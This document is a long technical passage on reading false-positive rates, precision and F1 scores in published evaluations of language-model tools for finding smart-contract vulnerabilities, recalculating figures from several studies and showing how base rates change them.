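In every row, the "false positive rate" and the precision add up to 100%, as they must if the rate is the share of alarms that are false. When a paper omits precision, a reader can recover it from F1 and recall (here called the detection rate). F1 is 2ps / (p + s), where p is precision and s is recall, and solving for p gives:

p = F1 × s / (2s − F1)

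For GPTScan, this is 0.0177 × 0.0137 / (0.0274 − 0.0177), or 2.5%. The same calculation gives 0.99% for LLMSmartAudit and 19.8% for Hound. Hound's F1 is almost twice its recall, so the denominator is close to zero and rounding in either figure can change the result by several percentage points.

In a footnote to a later table, Hu and colleagues define the false-positive rate as false positives divided by the total number of findings. The implied base rates also show that it can't be the share of safe units flagged. Under that reading, GPTScan's rate of 97.50% and precision of 2.50% would require about 65% of the units to be vulnerable. LLMSmartAudit's figures would require 3% and Hound's 97%, even though all three tools ran on the same projects.

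Even a reader who interprets this rate correctly can't learn much from it about the number of alarms. Recall divided by precision gives the number of alarms per known flaw in the code. LLMSmartAudit's "false positive rate" was 99% and Hound's was 80%, but LLMSmartAudit raised about 32 alarms per known flaw and Hound about 0.03, a thousandfold difference.

The rate also depends on how many flaws the test projects contained. Heimdallr, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a rate of 47.36%, or roughly nine false alarms for every ten real ones. If it reviewed code with a tenth as many flaws per line, found the same share of them, and raised as many false alarms per line, it would raise nine false alarms for each real one, and the rate would be 90%. Hu and colleagues give no count of safe units, because a tool that lists findings could have listed any number of others, so nobody can calculate f from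 their results.

A test that includes no safe code cannot measure f either. *SMARTINV* (Wang, Pei and Yang, 2024) reports a "false positive rate" of 10.39% for SmartInv, which infers rules that a contract should obey and looks for ways to break them. The test used 1,241 contracts, all of them buggy. SmartInv raised 1,111 correct alarms and 129 incorrect ones, so the reported rate is the share of its alarms that were incorrect (129 out of 1,240, or 10.4%). The rates for six other tools are also shares of their alarms. SmarTest, for example, raised 140 correct alarms and 100 incorrect ones, for a reported rate of 41.67%.

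A reader who takes the 10.39% for f could greatly underestimate how many false alarms SmartInv raises. On a larger set of 89,621 deployed contracts, the tool reported 51,505 bugs, or 57 for every 100 contracts. If each bug was in a different contract and f was 10.39%, the Rogan–Gladen correction would put the base rate at about 53%. Half of all contracts may be buggy in some broad sense, since Wang and colleagues said that 90% of the reports came from confirmed bugs. But the share with exploitable flaws is probably closer to 1%, and an auditor who cares only about those would count nearly all of the reports as false alarms. SmartInv's false-positive rate on deployed contracts would then be over 50%.

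One paper can use "false positive rate" in both senses. Sun and colleagues criticised an earlier test of GPT-4 and Claude on 38 types of flaw for a false positive rate of around 96%. Precision in that test was about 4%, so the 96% was the share of alarms that were false. The 4.39% they reported for GPTScan uses the other sense, so the two figures don't show a 22-fold improvement. A fairer comparison uses their results on Web3Bugs, a collection of projects from audit contests, where 30 of GPTScan's 70 alarms were false, or 43%.

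### Check the unit when the rate does divide by safe code

If a test set has no vulnerable code, every alarm is false and the false discovery rate is 100%. Any lower "false positive rate" from such a test must therefore be the share of safe units that were flagged. Sun and colleagues' 4.39% comes from one such set, Top200, which contains 303 projects from among the most valuable contracts on six blockchains. They assumed these projects had no notable flaws because the code was widely used and well audited.

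Each unit was a project paired with one type of flaw, so a project tested for five types would count five times. Top200 had 296 such units, and GPTScan wrongly flagged 13 of them. Those 13 false alarms could have affected at most 13 of the 303 projects, so the rate per project was at most 4.3%, almost the same as the rate per unit.

The rate may still understate false positives on other code. Seventeen of the projects would not compile, which prevented GPTScan from running its final check. Sun and colleagues recorded the affected flaw types as not detected, which counts as correct on a set with no known flaws. The projects were also small, with about two files each. On Web3Bugs, where projects averaged 36 files, GPTScan wrongly flagged 30 of 184 safe units, or 16.3%.

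GPTScan ran on GPT-3.5, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. The same is true of the results in *Logic Meets Magic* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Logic Meets Magic* tested five general-purpose models on the Top200 code, one file at a time. Each model was asked whether the contract was vulnerable to any attack and told to answer yes or no. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 846 of the 997 files, a rate of 0.85, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 777, a rate of 0.78. Yi-large had the lowest rate, 0.45. These rates are also shares of safe units, in this case files. A project with several files has several chances to set off an alarm, so the rate per project would be higher still.

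Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used newer models in LogicScan, a tool that collects the safety checks established contracts have in common and looks for contracts that lack them. On a version of Top200, it raised 18 false alarms, and they reported a false-positive rate of 7.1%, defined as FP/(FP+TN). Dividing 18 by 0.071 implies about 254 safe units. They scored alarms by function, but the contracts in Top200 must contain far more than 254 functions between them, so the denominator is probably a count of contracts or projects, although they do not define it.

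Gao and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode without the rest of LogicScan, and it raised 40 false alarms on the same code. If the denominator was again 254, its false-positive rate was about 16%. LogicScan's false-positive rate was 29% on Web3Bugs, four times its rate on Top200. They left out the Top200 false alarms when calculating LogicScan's overall precision of 70.2%. Including them would lower it to 65.6%.

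Another recent test used safe contracts that were harder to recognise as safe. In *Benchmarking LLM-Based Static Analysis for Secure Smart Contract Development*, Susan, Arusoaie and Lucanu (2026) gave 15 models 88 pairs of nearly identical contracts, in which one contract had a particular flaw and the other did not. After the researchers removed names that gave the flaw away, the models reported it in 9% to 35% of the safe contracts.

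Those rates count a false alarm only if the model reported the flaw that distinguished the pair. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast produced 822 findings on the 176 contracts. It reported the flaw under test in 38 vulnerable contracts and 24 safe ones, for a false-positive rate of 27%. Most of its other findings concerned something else and did not affect the score. Some may have been real, but a reviewer would have had to read all 822, nearly five per contract.

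The table compares the six sources.

| Source | Reported rate | Denominator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 80% to 99%, three existing tools | alarms | a finding |
| Wang and colleagues | 10.39% | alarms | a reported bug |
| Sun and colleagues | 4.39% | safe units | a project paired with one flaw type |
| Gao and colleagues | 7.1% | safe units | not defined, probably a contract |
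| Xiao, Wang and colleagues | 45% to 85%, five models | safe units | a file |
| Susan and colleagues | 9% to 35%, 15 models | safe units | a contract paired with one flaw type |

None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. Susan and colleagues excluded expensive models because they wanted to know what was affordable for routine screening. An auditor who plans to use a newer model should measure its false-positive rate instead of taking one from the table.

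Published rates are also worth recalculating when a paper gives the counts. Xiao, Wang and colleagues list a precision of 0.82 for one model's alarms about oracles, the services that supply a contract with outside data such as prices. But the model raised 9 true alarms and 14 false ones, so its precision was 0.39. The 0.82 matches the model's recall, so it may be a copying error.

### Convert the rate into a number of alarms

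Suppose an auditor screens 10,000 contracts, of which 0.1% are vulnerable, with a tool that has 80% recall and GPTScan's false-positive rate of 4.39%. Ten contracts are vulnerable, and the tool flags 8 of them. It also flags 4.39% of the 9,990 safe contracts, or about 439. The auditor has about 447 alarms to review, and 1.8% of them are real.

Sun and colleagues concluded from the 4.39% that GPTScan was suitable for scanning token contracts on a massive scale. They also cited its 90.91% precision on DefiHacks, a set of token contracts that attackers had robbed. But 14 of the 34 units in that set were vulnerable, a base rate of 41%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the 71% recall and 5% false-positive rate from the same test would give a precision of 1.4%.

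The next table repeats the calculation with other published rates. It treats each study's unit of analysis as one contract and assumes 80% recall, so every row has 8 real alarms.

| False-positive rate | Source of the rate | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.39% | GPTScan on Top200 | 439 | 1.8% |
| 7.1% | LogicScan on Top200 | 709 | 1.1% |
| about 16% | GPT-5.2 alone on Top200 | about 1,600 | 0.5% |
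| 78% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Top200 | about 7,800 | 0.1% |

In the last row, the tool flags 80% of the vulnerable contracts and 78% of the safe ones. Its precision is the same as the base rate, so the auditor would do about as well by picking contracts at random.

The tests in the first two rows cannot establish which tool raises fewer false alarms. GPTScan raised only 13, few enough for chance to matter. The 95% Poisson interval for its rate runs from about 2.3% to 7.5%, or 230 to 750 false alarms in the auditor's batch, and overlaps LogicScan's interval of about 4% to 11%.

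An auditor can also work backwards from the precision they need. The odds that an alarm is real are p / (1 − p), and they equal the prior odds multiplied by s / f. Solving for f gives:

f = sπ(1 − p) / (p(1 − π))

With 80% recall and a base rate of 0.1%, the false-positive rate must again be no higher than about 0.08% for at least half of the alarms to be real. GPTScan's rate on Top200 was about 55 times that limit.

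| Target precision | Highest f at a 1% base rate | Highest f at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3% | 0.72% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 0.32% |
| 50% | 0.81% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.009% |

A false-positive rate of 4.39% is low enough for 10% precision if one contract in a hundred is vulnerable, but six times too high if one in a thousand is. The choice of target depends on how much review work the auditor can do.

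The same formula can convert a false discovery rate into a false-positive rate when the test set's base rate is known. In GPTScan's test on Web3Bugs, recall was 83.3%, precision was 57.1% and 48 of the 232 units were vulnerable, a base rate of 20.7%. The formula then gives a false-positive rate of 16.3%, which matches the 30 false alarms among 184 safe units.

### Test enough safe contracts to show that the rate is low

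A tool can raise no false alarms in a small test and still have too high a false-positive rate. If its true rate is f and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n safe contracts is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f reasonably compatible with such a result is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05 gives f ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which also gives an upper limit on the base rate when a random sample of code contains no flaws.

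In one experiment, Susan and colleagues gave the models step-by-step instructions and the output of Slither, a conventional code analyser. One version of Qwen3 raised no false alarms on the 88 safe contracts, so its precision in the test was 100%. By the rule of three, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.4%. It found only 17 of the 88 flaws, a recall of 19%. At a base rate of 0.1%, a tool with that recall and a 3.4% false-positive rate would have a precision of 0.6%.

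Even that bound is a little too favorable to Qwen3, which had the lowest false-positive rate of 18 configurations. The best of many results is usually partly luck, and the rule of three applies fully only to a tool chosen before seeing the test results. To be safe, an auditor who picks the winner of a comparison should test it again on new contracts.

To show that a tool's false-positive rate is below 0.08%, it must be tested on 3 / 0.0008, or 3,750, safe contracts without raising a false alarm. If it raises one, the 3 becomes 4.7 and the test requires about 5,900 contracts. If it raises two, the 3 becomes 6.3 and the test requires about 7,900. Sun and colleagues had 296 safe units in Top200, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues had 997 files.

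A tool also needs a true false-positive rate well below the limit to pass such a test reliably. If the rate is exactly 0.08%, the tool has only a 5% chance of screening 3,750 safe contracts without a false alarm. At 0.02% the chance is 47%, and at 0.01% it is 69%. An auditor cannot yet rely on a tool that fails the test, though the tool may still be adequate.

When vulnerabilities are rare, an auditor can estimate a tool's false-positive rate without the great expense of auditing 3,750 contracts to confirm that they are safe. The auditor can run the tool on a random sample of 3,750 ordinary contracts and review only the alarms, because a contract that the tool passes cannot be a false alarm, whether it is safe or not. At a base rate of 0.1%, the sample would contain about four vulnerable contracts, too few to noticeably change the rate's denominator. A tool with a false-positive rate of 0.08%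 would raise about three false alarms and three real ones, so the auditor would examine six contracts closely. Measuring recall still requires contracts with known flaws.

### Allow for repeated questions and repeated runs

A false-positive rate for one question can be much lower than the rate for a whole screen. Suppose the auditor asks a model about 38 types of flaw in turn, and the model wrongly answers yes to each question for 1% of safe contracts. If its mistakes are independent, they add up across questions as they would across the functions in a contract, and the screen flags about 32% of safe contracts. In general, k independent questions with the same rate f flag this share:

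1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

When Xiao, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini a general question about code from Top200, its false-positive rate was 85%. In their second experiment, they used code from Web3Bugs and asked about one type of flaw at a time. The rate was 36% for access control, which concerns who may call a function, and between 7% and 11% for each of the other five types. They took this as evidence that a better prompt can greatly reduce false alarms.

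But an auditor who wants to find all six types has to ask all six questions. If the six rates applied to the same files and the mistakes were independent, GPT-4o-mini would flag 58% of safe files at least once. That is still lower than 85%, but the two experiments used different code, so the difference may not be entirely due to the prompt.

In practice, the mistakes are unlikely to be independent. If they overlapped as much as possible, the combined rate would equal the largest single rate, 36%. If no two fell on the same file, it would be the sum of the six rates, 75%. For the 38 questions at 1% each, the corresponding limits are 1% and 38%.

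Mistakes are likely to cluster within contracts. Gao and colleagues examined 75 of LogicScan's false alarms and found that 38 came from contracts with a legitimate but unusual design, and 13 from contracts that made the necessary check in a different function from the one under review. Either feature could easily mislead a model on several questions about the same contract.

Clustering can greatly reduce the share of safe contracts that are flagged. Suppose 90% of safe contracts never cause a mistake, and the remaining 10% are confusing enough to cause one on 10% of questions. The average is still 1% per question. After 38 questions, nearly all of the confusing contracts have at least one false alarm and none of the others do, so the screen flags 9.8% of safe contracts instead of 32%.

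Clustering reduces the number of contracts flagged, but not the number of alarms. Each contract gets 38 questions with an average error rate of 1%, so 10,000 safe contracts produce about 3,800 wrong answers with or without clustering. Clustering therefore helps a reviewer who can dismiss all the alarms on a contract together much more than one who has to investigate each reported flaw separately.

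Running a model several times and keeping any flaw it reports has a similar effect. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent mistakes, five runs would flag 23% of safe contracts. But repeated runs of the same model on the same code are probably far from independent. Hu and colleagues ran Heimdallr three times on one project with each of several models, at a setting that allows some randomness, and the serious findings were nearly the same each time. If that is typical, extra runs add few false alarms and find few additional flaws.

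An auditor can avoid guessing at the dependence by testing the whole procedure as one unit. The auditor puts every safe contract through all the questions and runs, and counts it as one false alarm if any of them flags it. The 3,750 contracts needed to show a rate below 0.08% are then enough for the whole screen, however many questions it contains.

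## Compare an F1 score with the right baseline

A tool that flags almost every contract can get an F1 of 0.68 on one test set, while a tool that separates vulnerable code from safe code fairly well can get only 0.2 on another, because F1 depends on the share of test units that are vulnerable. To interpret an F1 score, a reader needs to know that share and the score that a rule with no skill would get on the same units.

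### How the base rate changes F1

The formula for F1 uses the same true and false positives as the formula for precision. It also needs the number of vulnerable units that the tool misses, which is π(1 − s)N among N units. Putting these counts into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and cancelling N gives:

F1 = 2πs / (π(1 + s) + (1 − π)f)

An equivalent formula appears in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). As vulnerabilities become rarer, F1 falls even if the tool's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) calculates F1 for a classifier with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The score is 0.842 when half of the cases are positive and 0.016 when one in a thousand is.

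Comparing F1 scores from test sets with different base rates is a mistake. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) gives an example with two artificial data sets, one easy and one hard. Changing the share of anomalies was enough to give the hard one the higher F1.

The base rate can also determine which of two tools has the higher F1. Suppose the vendor's tool has 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and a second tool has 40% recall and a 0.5% false-positive rate. If half the contracts in a test set are vulnerable, the vendor's tool scores 0.86 and the second tool 0.57. At a base rate of 1%, the vendor's tool scores 0.24 and the second tool 0.42. The two tie at a base rate of about 4%.

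In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020), Brabec, Komárek and colleagues warned that researchers could exploit such reversals by picking a base rate at which their own classifier wins. They recommended plotting F1 against the base rate instead of reporting a single value. One test set is enough for every base rate, because the formula needs only s and f. They also advised against discarding test units to match the real base rate, since a smaller sample gives less reliable estimates of both error rates. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses a related score, calibrated F1, which keeps the measured error rates but replaces the test set's base rate with a fixed one.

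F1 can also hide a high false-positive rate, because it leaves out true negatives. In another of Baygin and colleagues' examples, a classifier has 90 hits, 10 misses and 10 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.90 whether the test set contains 10 negative cases or 10,010, although it has wrongly flagged all the negative cases in the smaller set and only 0.1% of those in the larger one. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that an AI model that judges other models' answers can likewise have a high F1 if it is excellent on positive cases but poor on negative ones.

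The extreme case is a test set with no safe code, such as the one in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026). Any tool that flags anything then has 100% precision, and a rule that flags everything has a perfect F1 of 1.

When a paper gives F1, recall and the base rate, a reader can solve the formula for the false-positive rate:

f = π(2s / F1 − 1 − s) / (1 − π)

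### What a rule with no skill scores

A no-skill rule flags units without regard to their content. If it flags a share q of all units, it can expect to flag the same share of the vulnerable ones and of the safe ones, so s and f both equal q. The formula then simplifies, and the rule scores about:

2πq / (π + q)

This score rises with q. The reason is easier to see if F1 is written as twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of two counts, the vulnerable units and the flagged units. A guesser who flags twice as many units can expect twice as many true positives. But the denominator less than doubles, because the number of vulnerable units stays the same. The guesser therefore does best by flagging everything, which scores:

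2π / (1 + π)

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that flagging everything is the best strategy at any base rate for a classifier with no information. They also saw this behaviour in a system they had built to label biomedical articles with terms from a vocabulary of 26,853. They tuned it to maximise the average of the F1 scores for each term, and it applied several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. The system had no useful information about those terms, so flagging freely gave the best expected score.

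Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derived the same maximum and proposed it as a minimum requirement for any new classifier. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) proved that no rule that ignores its input can do better on average. Some ordinary classifiers fail this requirement. In heart-disease records where 139 of 303 patients were ill, flagging everyone gives an F1 score of 0.629, and two of the five standard algorithms that Van de Bijl and colleagues trained on these records scored lower.

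The next table compares the vendor's tool with a coin flip, which flags half of the units, and with flagging everything.

| Base rate | Vendor's tool | Coin flip | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.0196 | 0.0198 |
| 0.1% | 0.031 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |

The choice of baseline matters most when vulnerable code is common. On a half-vulnerable test set, a tool with an F1 of 0.60 beats a coin flip but scores lower than a tool that flags everything. A tool can raise its F1 on such a set just by flagging more code. *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) tested ways of choosing worked examples for a model's prompt. On balanced sets, some methods raised F1 by making the model flag much more code, while accuracy stayed close to 50%.

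For any F1 score, there is a base rate at which flagging everything would match it:

π = F1 / (2 − F1)

In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), the best of four off-the-shelf language models had an F1 of 5.36% by the paper's conservative measure. Flagging every function would match that score if 2.8% of the functions were vulnerable, and beat it if more were.

Accuracy and F1 together reveal something about the base rate even when a paper's summary omits it. The share of units that the tool got wrong is one minus accuracy, and the share that are true positives is:

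TP / N = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2(1 − F1))

*Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports an accuracy of 75.5% and an F1 of 77.2% for VulnLens, a detector that learns from code and structured explanations of it. For both figures to hold, true positives must have made up about 41% of the test set and errors another 24.5%. The base rate of vulnerable code was therefore between 41%, if every error was a false alarm, and 66%, if every error was a missed flaw. If it was 50%, VulnLens's F1 was about ten points higher than flagging everything would have achieved, but if it was above 63%, flagging everything would have had the higher F1. Readers can calculate the exact base rate from the precision, recall and false-positive rates that the paper also gives.

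A low F1 can still reflect real skill. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) tested detectors on PrimeVul, a collection of functions, few of them vulnerable. The best model, a fine-tuned UniXcoder, had an F1 of 20.69%, against about 4% for random guessing. A baseline of 4% implies that about 2% of the functions were vulnerable. If the model's precision and recall were both about 21%, its likelihood ratio was about 13.

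The same test included a second, harder baseline, a classifier that used only code metrics (simple measurements such as a program's size and complexity). It scored 20.32%. A model that beats random guessing has detected some signal, but in this test the much simpler classifier detected about as much.

### What a percentage gain over random means

Researchers sometimes report the percentage by which a tool's F1 exceeds a random baseline. When vulnerable units are much rarer than false alarms, the first term in the denominator of the F1 formula is negligible, so F1 is close to 2π × s / f. The score for flagging everything is close to 2π, so the ratio of the two scores is close to s / f, the likelihood ratio.

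For rare flaws, an F1 that is 20% above the baseline means a flag raises the odds of a vulnerability by about a fifth. If one contract in a thousand is vulnerable, about 1.2 in a thousand of the flagged ones will be. Precision can still be poor when the percentage gain is huge. At the same base rate, the vendor's tool scores more than 15 times the baseline, yet 98% of its alarms are false.

### GPT-4 and Claude on 52 robbed contracts

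*Do you still need a manual smart contract audit?* (David, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), one of the first studies of language models as contract auditors, claimed a 20% gain. It tested GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 on 52 contracts that attackers had already exploited, with total losses of $956 million. Each model got 38 yes-or-no questions about each contract, one for each type of flaw, so a unit was a contract paired with one flaw type. This is the test that Sun and colleagues criticised for a "false positive rate" of around 96%. Both models are long obsolete, but the published counts are useful for practising how to read an F1 score.

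The first four rows below give the counts for the two models and for random guessing. The counts for random guessing are fractional, so they are evidently averages over many runs. The other rows and the last column follow from the counts.

| | Claude | GPT-4 | Random guessing | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 26 | 32 | 36.54 | 73 |
| False positives | 578 | 740 | 962.42 | 1,868 |
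| False negatives | 47 | 41 | 39.21 | 0 |
| True negatives | 1,290 | 1,128 | 960.62 | 0 |
| Recall | 36% | 44% | 48% | 100% |
| False-positive rate | 31% | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | 4.3% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.0768 | 0.0757 | 0.0680 | 0.0725 |

The abstract says that the models outperformed random guessing by 20% in F1, but F1 scores calculated from the counts are 13% higher than random guessing for Claude and 11% higher for GPT-4. Compared with flagging everything, the gains are only 6% and 4%. The paper also gives GPT-4 the higher score, 0.077 to Claude's 0.076, but the counts give the reverse, so the labels look swapped. The comparison with random guessing is slightly imprecise because the totals differ. Asking 38 questions about 52 contracts should produce 1,976 answers, but each model's counts add up to 1,941 and the random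 ones to 1,999.

Claude's 13% gain over random guessing depends on a few answers. It would have been 21% if Claude had found two more of the 73 flaws, and almost zero if it had found three fewer.

David and colleagues also reported that the models correctly identified the vulnerability type in 40% of cases. This figure pools the two models, which together found 58 of a possible 146 flaws. Flipping a coin for each question would find 50% of the flaws, because half the answers would be yes. The models answered yes less often, so a fairer baseline is random guessing with the same number of yes answers as each model gave. This baseline would find about 23 flaws compared with Claude's 26, and about 29 compared with GPT-4's 32, so each model found about three more flaws than guessing would.

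Finding three extra flaws could easily be luck. Claude's recall was 4.7 percentage points higher than its false-positive rate, and GPT-4's was 4.2 points higher. With only 73 flaws in the test, the standard error of each difference is nearly 6 points, so the results are consistent with no skill. The true uncertainty is probably larger, since this calculation treats 38 answers about the same contract as independent. The test would have needed six to eight times as many flaws for differences of this size to be two standard errors above zero.

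The test also can't show how often either model would flag a safe contract, because attackers had exploited all 52 contracts in it. The false-positive rates of 31% and 40% come from questions about other types of flaw in those contracts. On average, a reviewer would have received 11 false alarms per contract from Claude and 14 from GPT-4.

David and colleagues pointed out several limits of their own:

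- The contracts may have contained flaws that nobody had reported, in which case some of the false alarms were real.
- The models may have seen descriptions of the attacks in their training data, which would make them look more skilful than they were.
- Seven contracts were too long for GPT-4, so the researchers cut off the excess code.
- The models did not always answer yes or no, so the researchers checked the answers by hand.
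- Naming the right type of flaw is less than an audit requires. A finding should describe the exact problem and ideally include a working attack.

They concluded that the models could not replace human auditors, and the counts support that conclusion more strongly than the 20% gain suggests.

### Two planted flaws, then fifteen

To rule out memory of past attacks, David and colleagues wrote five new contracts that they hoped were secure. They planted two flaws in each contract for one test and fifteen for another, then asked the same 38 questions about each contract. This gave 190 units per test, with 10 vulnerable in the first and 75 in the second.

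| | GPT-4, two flaws | GPT-4, fifteen flaws | Claude, two flaws | Claude, fifteen flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 2 of 10 | 59 of 75 | 4 of 10 | 26 of 75 |
| False alarms | 38 of 180 | 37 of 115 | 36 of 180 | 25 of 115 |
| Precision | 5% | 61.5% | 10% | 51% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.95 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| F1 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| F1 for flagging everything | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

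GPT-4 raised almost the same number of false alarms in both tests, but its precision was 12 times higher in the second. David and colleagues concluded that the models perform worse when fewer of the flaws they are asked about are present. Much of that effect comes from the base rate alone. In the second test, with fifteen flaws per contract, 39.5% of the units were vulnerable, compared with 5.3% in the first, with two. If GPT-4 had kept its error rates from the second test at the first test's base rate, its precision would have fallen from 61.5% to about 12%.

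The rest of the fall, from 12% to 5%, comes from a change in GPT-4's error rates. With fifteen flaws per contract, it found 79% of them and wrongly flagged 32% of the other units. With two, it found 20% and wrongly flagged 21%, so it was no better than guessing. Odds separate the two effects more cleanly. The odds that an alarm was real were 30 times higher with fifteen flaws per contract than with two. The base rate accounts for a factor of about 12 and the likelihood ratio for 2.6.

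Two hits out of ten give only a rough estimate of recall, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 56%. Even the upper end is well below 79%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the change. GPT-4 also answered yes to 51% of the questions about the more heavily flawed contracts, but only 21% of those about the others. Code with many flaws may have made it more likely to answer yes in general. The 78.7% recall that the abstract calls "remarkable" comes from contracts with fifteen planted flaws each, and may not apply to contracts with one or two.

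Claude's precision rose from 10% to 51% and its F1 from 0.16 to 0.41 between a test with two flaws per contract and one with fifteen. Its likelihood ratio was slightly lower in the second test, so the gains reflect the higher base rate rather than any improvement in skill. Claude's F1 was higher than the score from flagging everything in the first test, but lower in the second.

A tool can have some skill even if its F1 is below the baseline. In the second test, Claude's alarms were still more likely to be real than alarms raised at random. Its F1 was low because it flagged only 27% of the units, and flagging widely tends to raise F1 when flaws are common.

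In a more extreme example, David and colleagues tested one of the contracts with fifteen flaws after setting the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of their answers, to zero. Claude answered yes only once, correctly, but missed the other 14 flaws, so its F1 was 0.125. Random guessing found three flaws, raised 13 false alarms and scored 0.194. Claude's one correct answer may have been luck, since yes was the correct answer to 39% of the questions. But a reviewer with little time might prefer one correct alarm to 16 alarms of which 13 are false.

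### A model that nearly flags everything

The baseline can also change how models rank on a larger test set. In *Detect Llama*, Ince, Luo and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Meta's Code Llama and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to find eight types of flaw, and compared them with GPT-4. They downloaded about 600 popular Ethereum contracts for the test. Each contract's labels came from a vote among five conventional analysis tools, so the scores measure agreement with those tools, not with human auditors.

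The random baseline assigned each contract between zero and four flaws. Only contracts with zero counted as safe, so it flagged about four in five. Its F1 was 0.618, which is high for a rule with no skill. The reported precision and error rates imply that about 51% of the contracts were vulnerable, so flagging every contract would have given an F1 of about 0.68.

The table gives the results for judging whether a contract had any flaw. The last column shows the F1 score that the same error rates would produce if only 1% of contracts were vulnerable.

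| Model or rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | F1 in the test | F1 at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 78.2% | 23.0% | 3.4 | 0.776 | 0.064 |
| Detect Llama Foundation | 99.3% | 97.7% | 1.0 | 0.680 | 0.020 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 100% | 1 | about 0.68 | 0.020 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.7% | 45.1% | 1.6 | 0.675 | 0.031 |
| GPT-4 | 64.6% | 32.4% | 2.0 | 0.660 | 0.038 |
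| Random | 79.0% | 80.5% | 1.0 | 0.618 | 0.019 |
| Detect Llama Instruct | 44.3% | 13.6% | 3.3 | 0.563 | 0.059 |

The abstract presents Detect Llama Foundation as one of the two best models because its F1 of 0.68 beat both versions of GPT-4. But the model flagged nearly every contract, safe or vulnerable, and its F1 was no better than the score from flagging them all. GPT-4 had a lower F1 even though its alarms were far more informative about which contracts were vulnerable.

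Detect Llama Instruct had the lowest F1 in the table, below that of random guessing, but the second-highest likelihood ratio. At a base rate of 1%, its F1 would rank second. An auditor who chose between the two Detect Llama models by F1 would pick the one that could hardly tell safe contracts from vulnerable ones.

Ince and colleagues decided that this question was not the best measure because random guessing did well on it. They used a weighted average of the F1 scores for the eight types of flaw instead, and Detect Llama Foundation scored 0.568 and GPT-4 0.218. But the highest score for any one type is 0.493, and an average can't exceed its largest component, so the 0.568 can't be right if the individual scores are.

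Even the F1 score of 0.493 for arithmetic flaws is close to the 0.49 that flagging every contract would score, given that the accuracy and precision figures imply 32% of contracts had such a flaw. Detect Llama Foundation did better on locked Ether, the flaw that traps money in a contract. About 20% of contracts had that flaw, and 62.5% of the model's alarms were correct, although it found only a quarter of the cases.

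### When F1 is a fair summary

Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, argued that F1 is "based on a mistake" and unsuitable in most contexts. His criticism is reasonable for rare vulnerabilities, but F1 can fairly rank tools that reviewed the same units if the base rate in those units is close to the rate in the code the tools will screen. F1 also suits tools that produce a list of findings, because it doesn't need a count of true negatives. Lipton and colleagues considered precision and recall more informative when reported separately, but accepted that choosing a competition winner may require a single score.

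F1 also implies a trade-off between real findings and false alarms, which has to match the auditor's priorities. Suppose a tool gives each unit an accurate probability of being vulnerable. Lipton and colleagues proved that, to maximise F1, the tool should flag every unit whose probability is at least half of the best F1 it can achieve. If its best F1 is 0.8, the threshold is 40%, and at that threshold the auditor accepts 1.5 false alarms for one more real finding. If its best F1 is 0.04, the threshold is 2%, and the auditor accepts 49 false alarms for one more real finding.

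The exchange rate between missed flaws and false alarms therefore depends on how well the tool performs, when it should depend on what a missed flaw and an hour of review cost. Baygin and colleagues compared five thresholds for one classifier, on data where 10% of cases were positive and a missed case cost 20 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold with the highest F1 (0.738) had the highest cost, and the one with the lowest F1 (0.515) had the lowest.

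## Check that the test set resembles the code to be screened

The precision formula lets an auditor replace a test set's base rate with a realistic one while keeping the tool's measured sensitivity and false-positive rate. This works only if the vulnerable and safe units in the test are like those the tool will screen. Unusually obvious flaws in the test will make the measured sensitivity too high, and unusually plain safe code will make the measured false-positive rate too low. Using a realistic base rate won't correct either error.

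### Obvious cases and healthy controls

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect, because patients range from the plainly ill to the plainly healthy, and a test is most accurate at the two ends. Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced cancers but only 50% of early ones. It gives a false positive for 2% of healthy people, but for 20% of people with another illness that causes similar symptoms. A study comparing patients who have advanced cancer with healthy students would give a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.02, or about 48.

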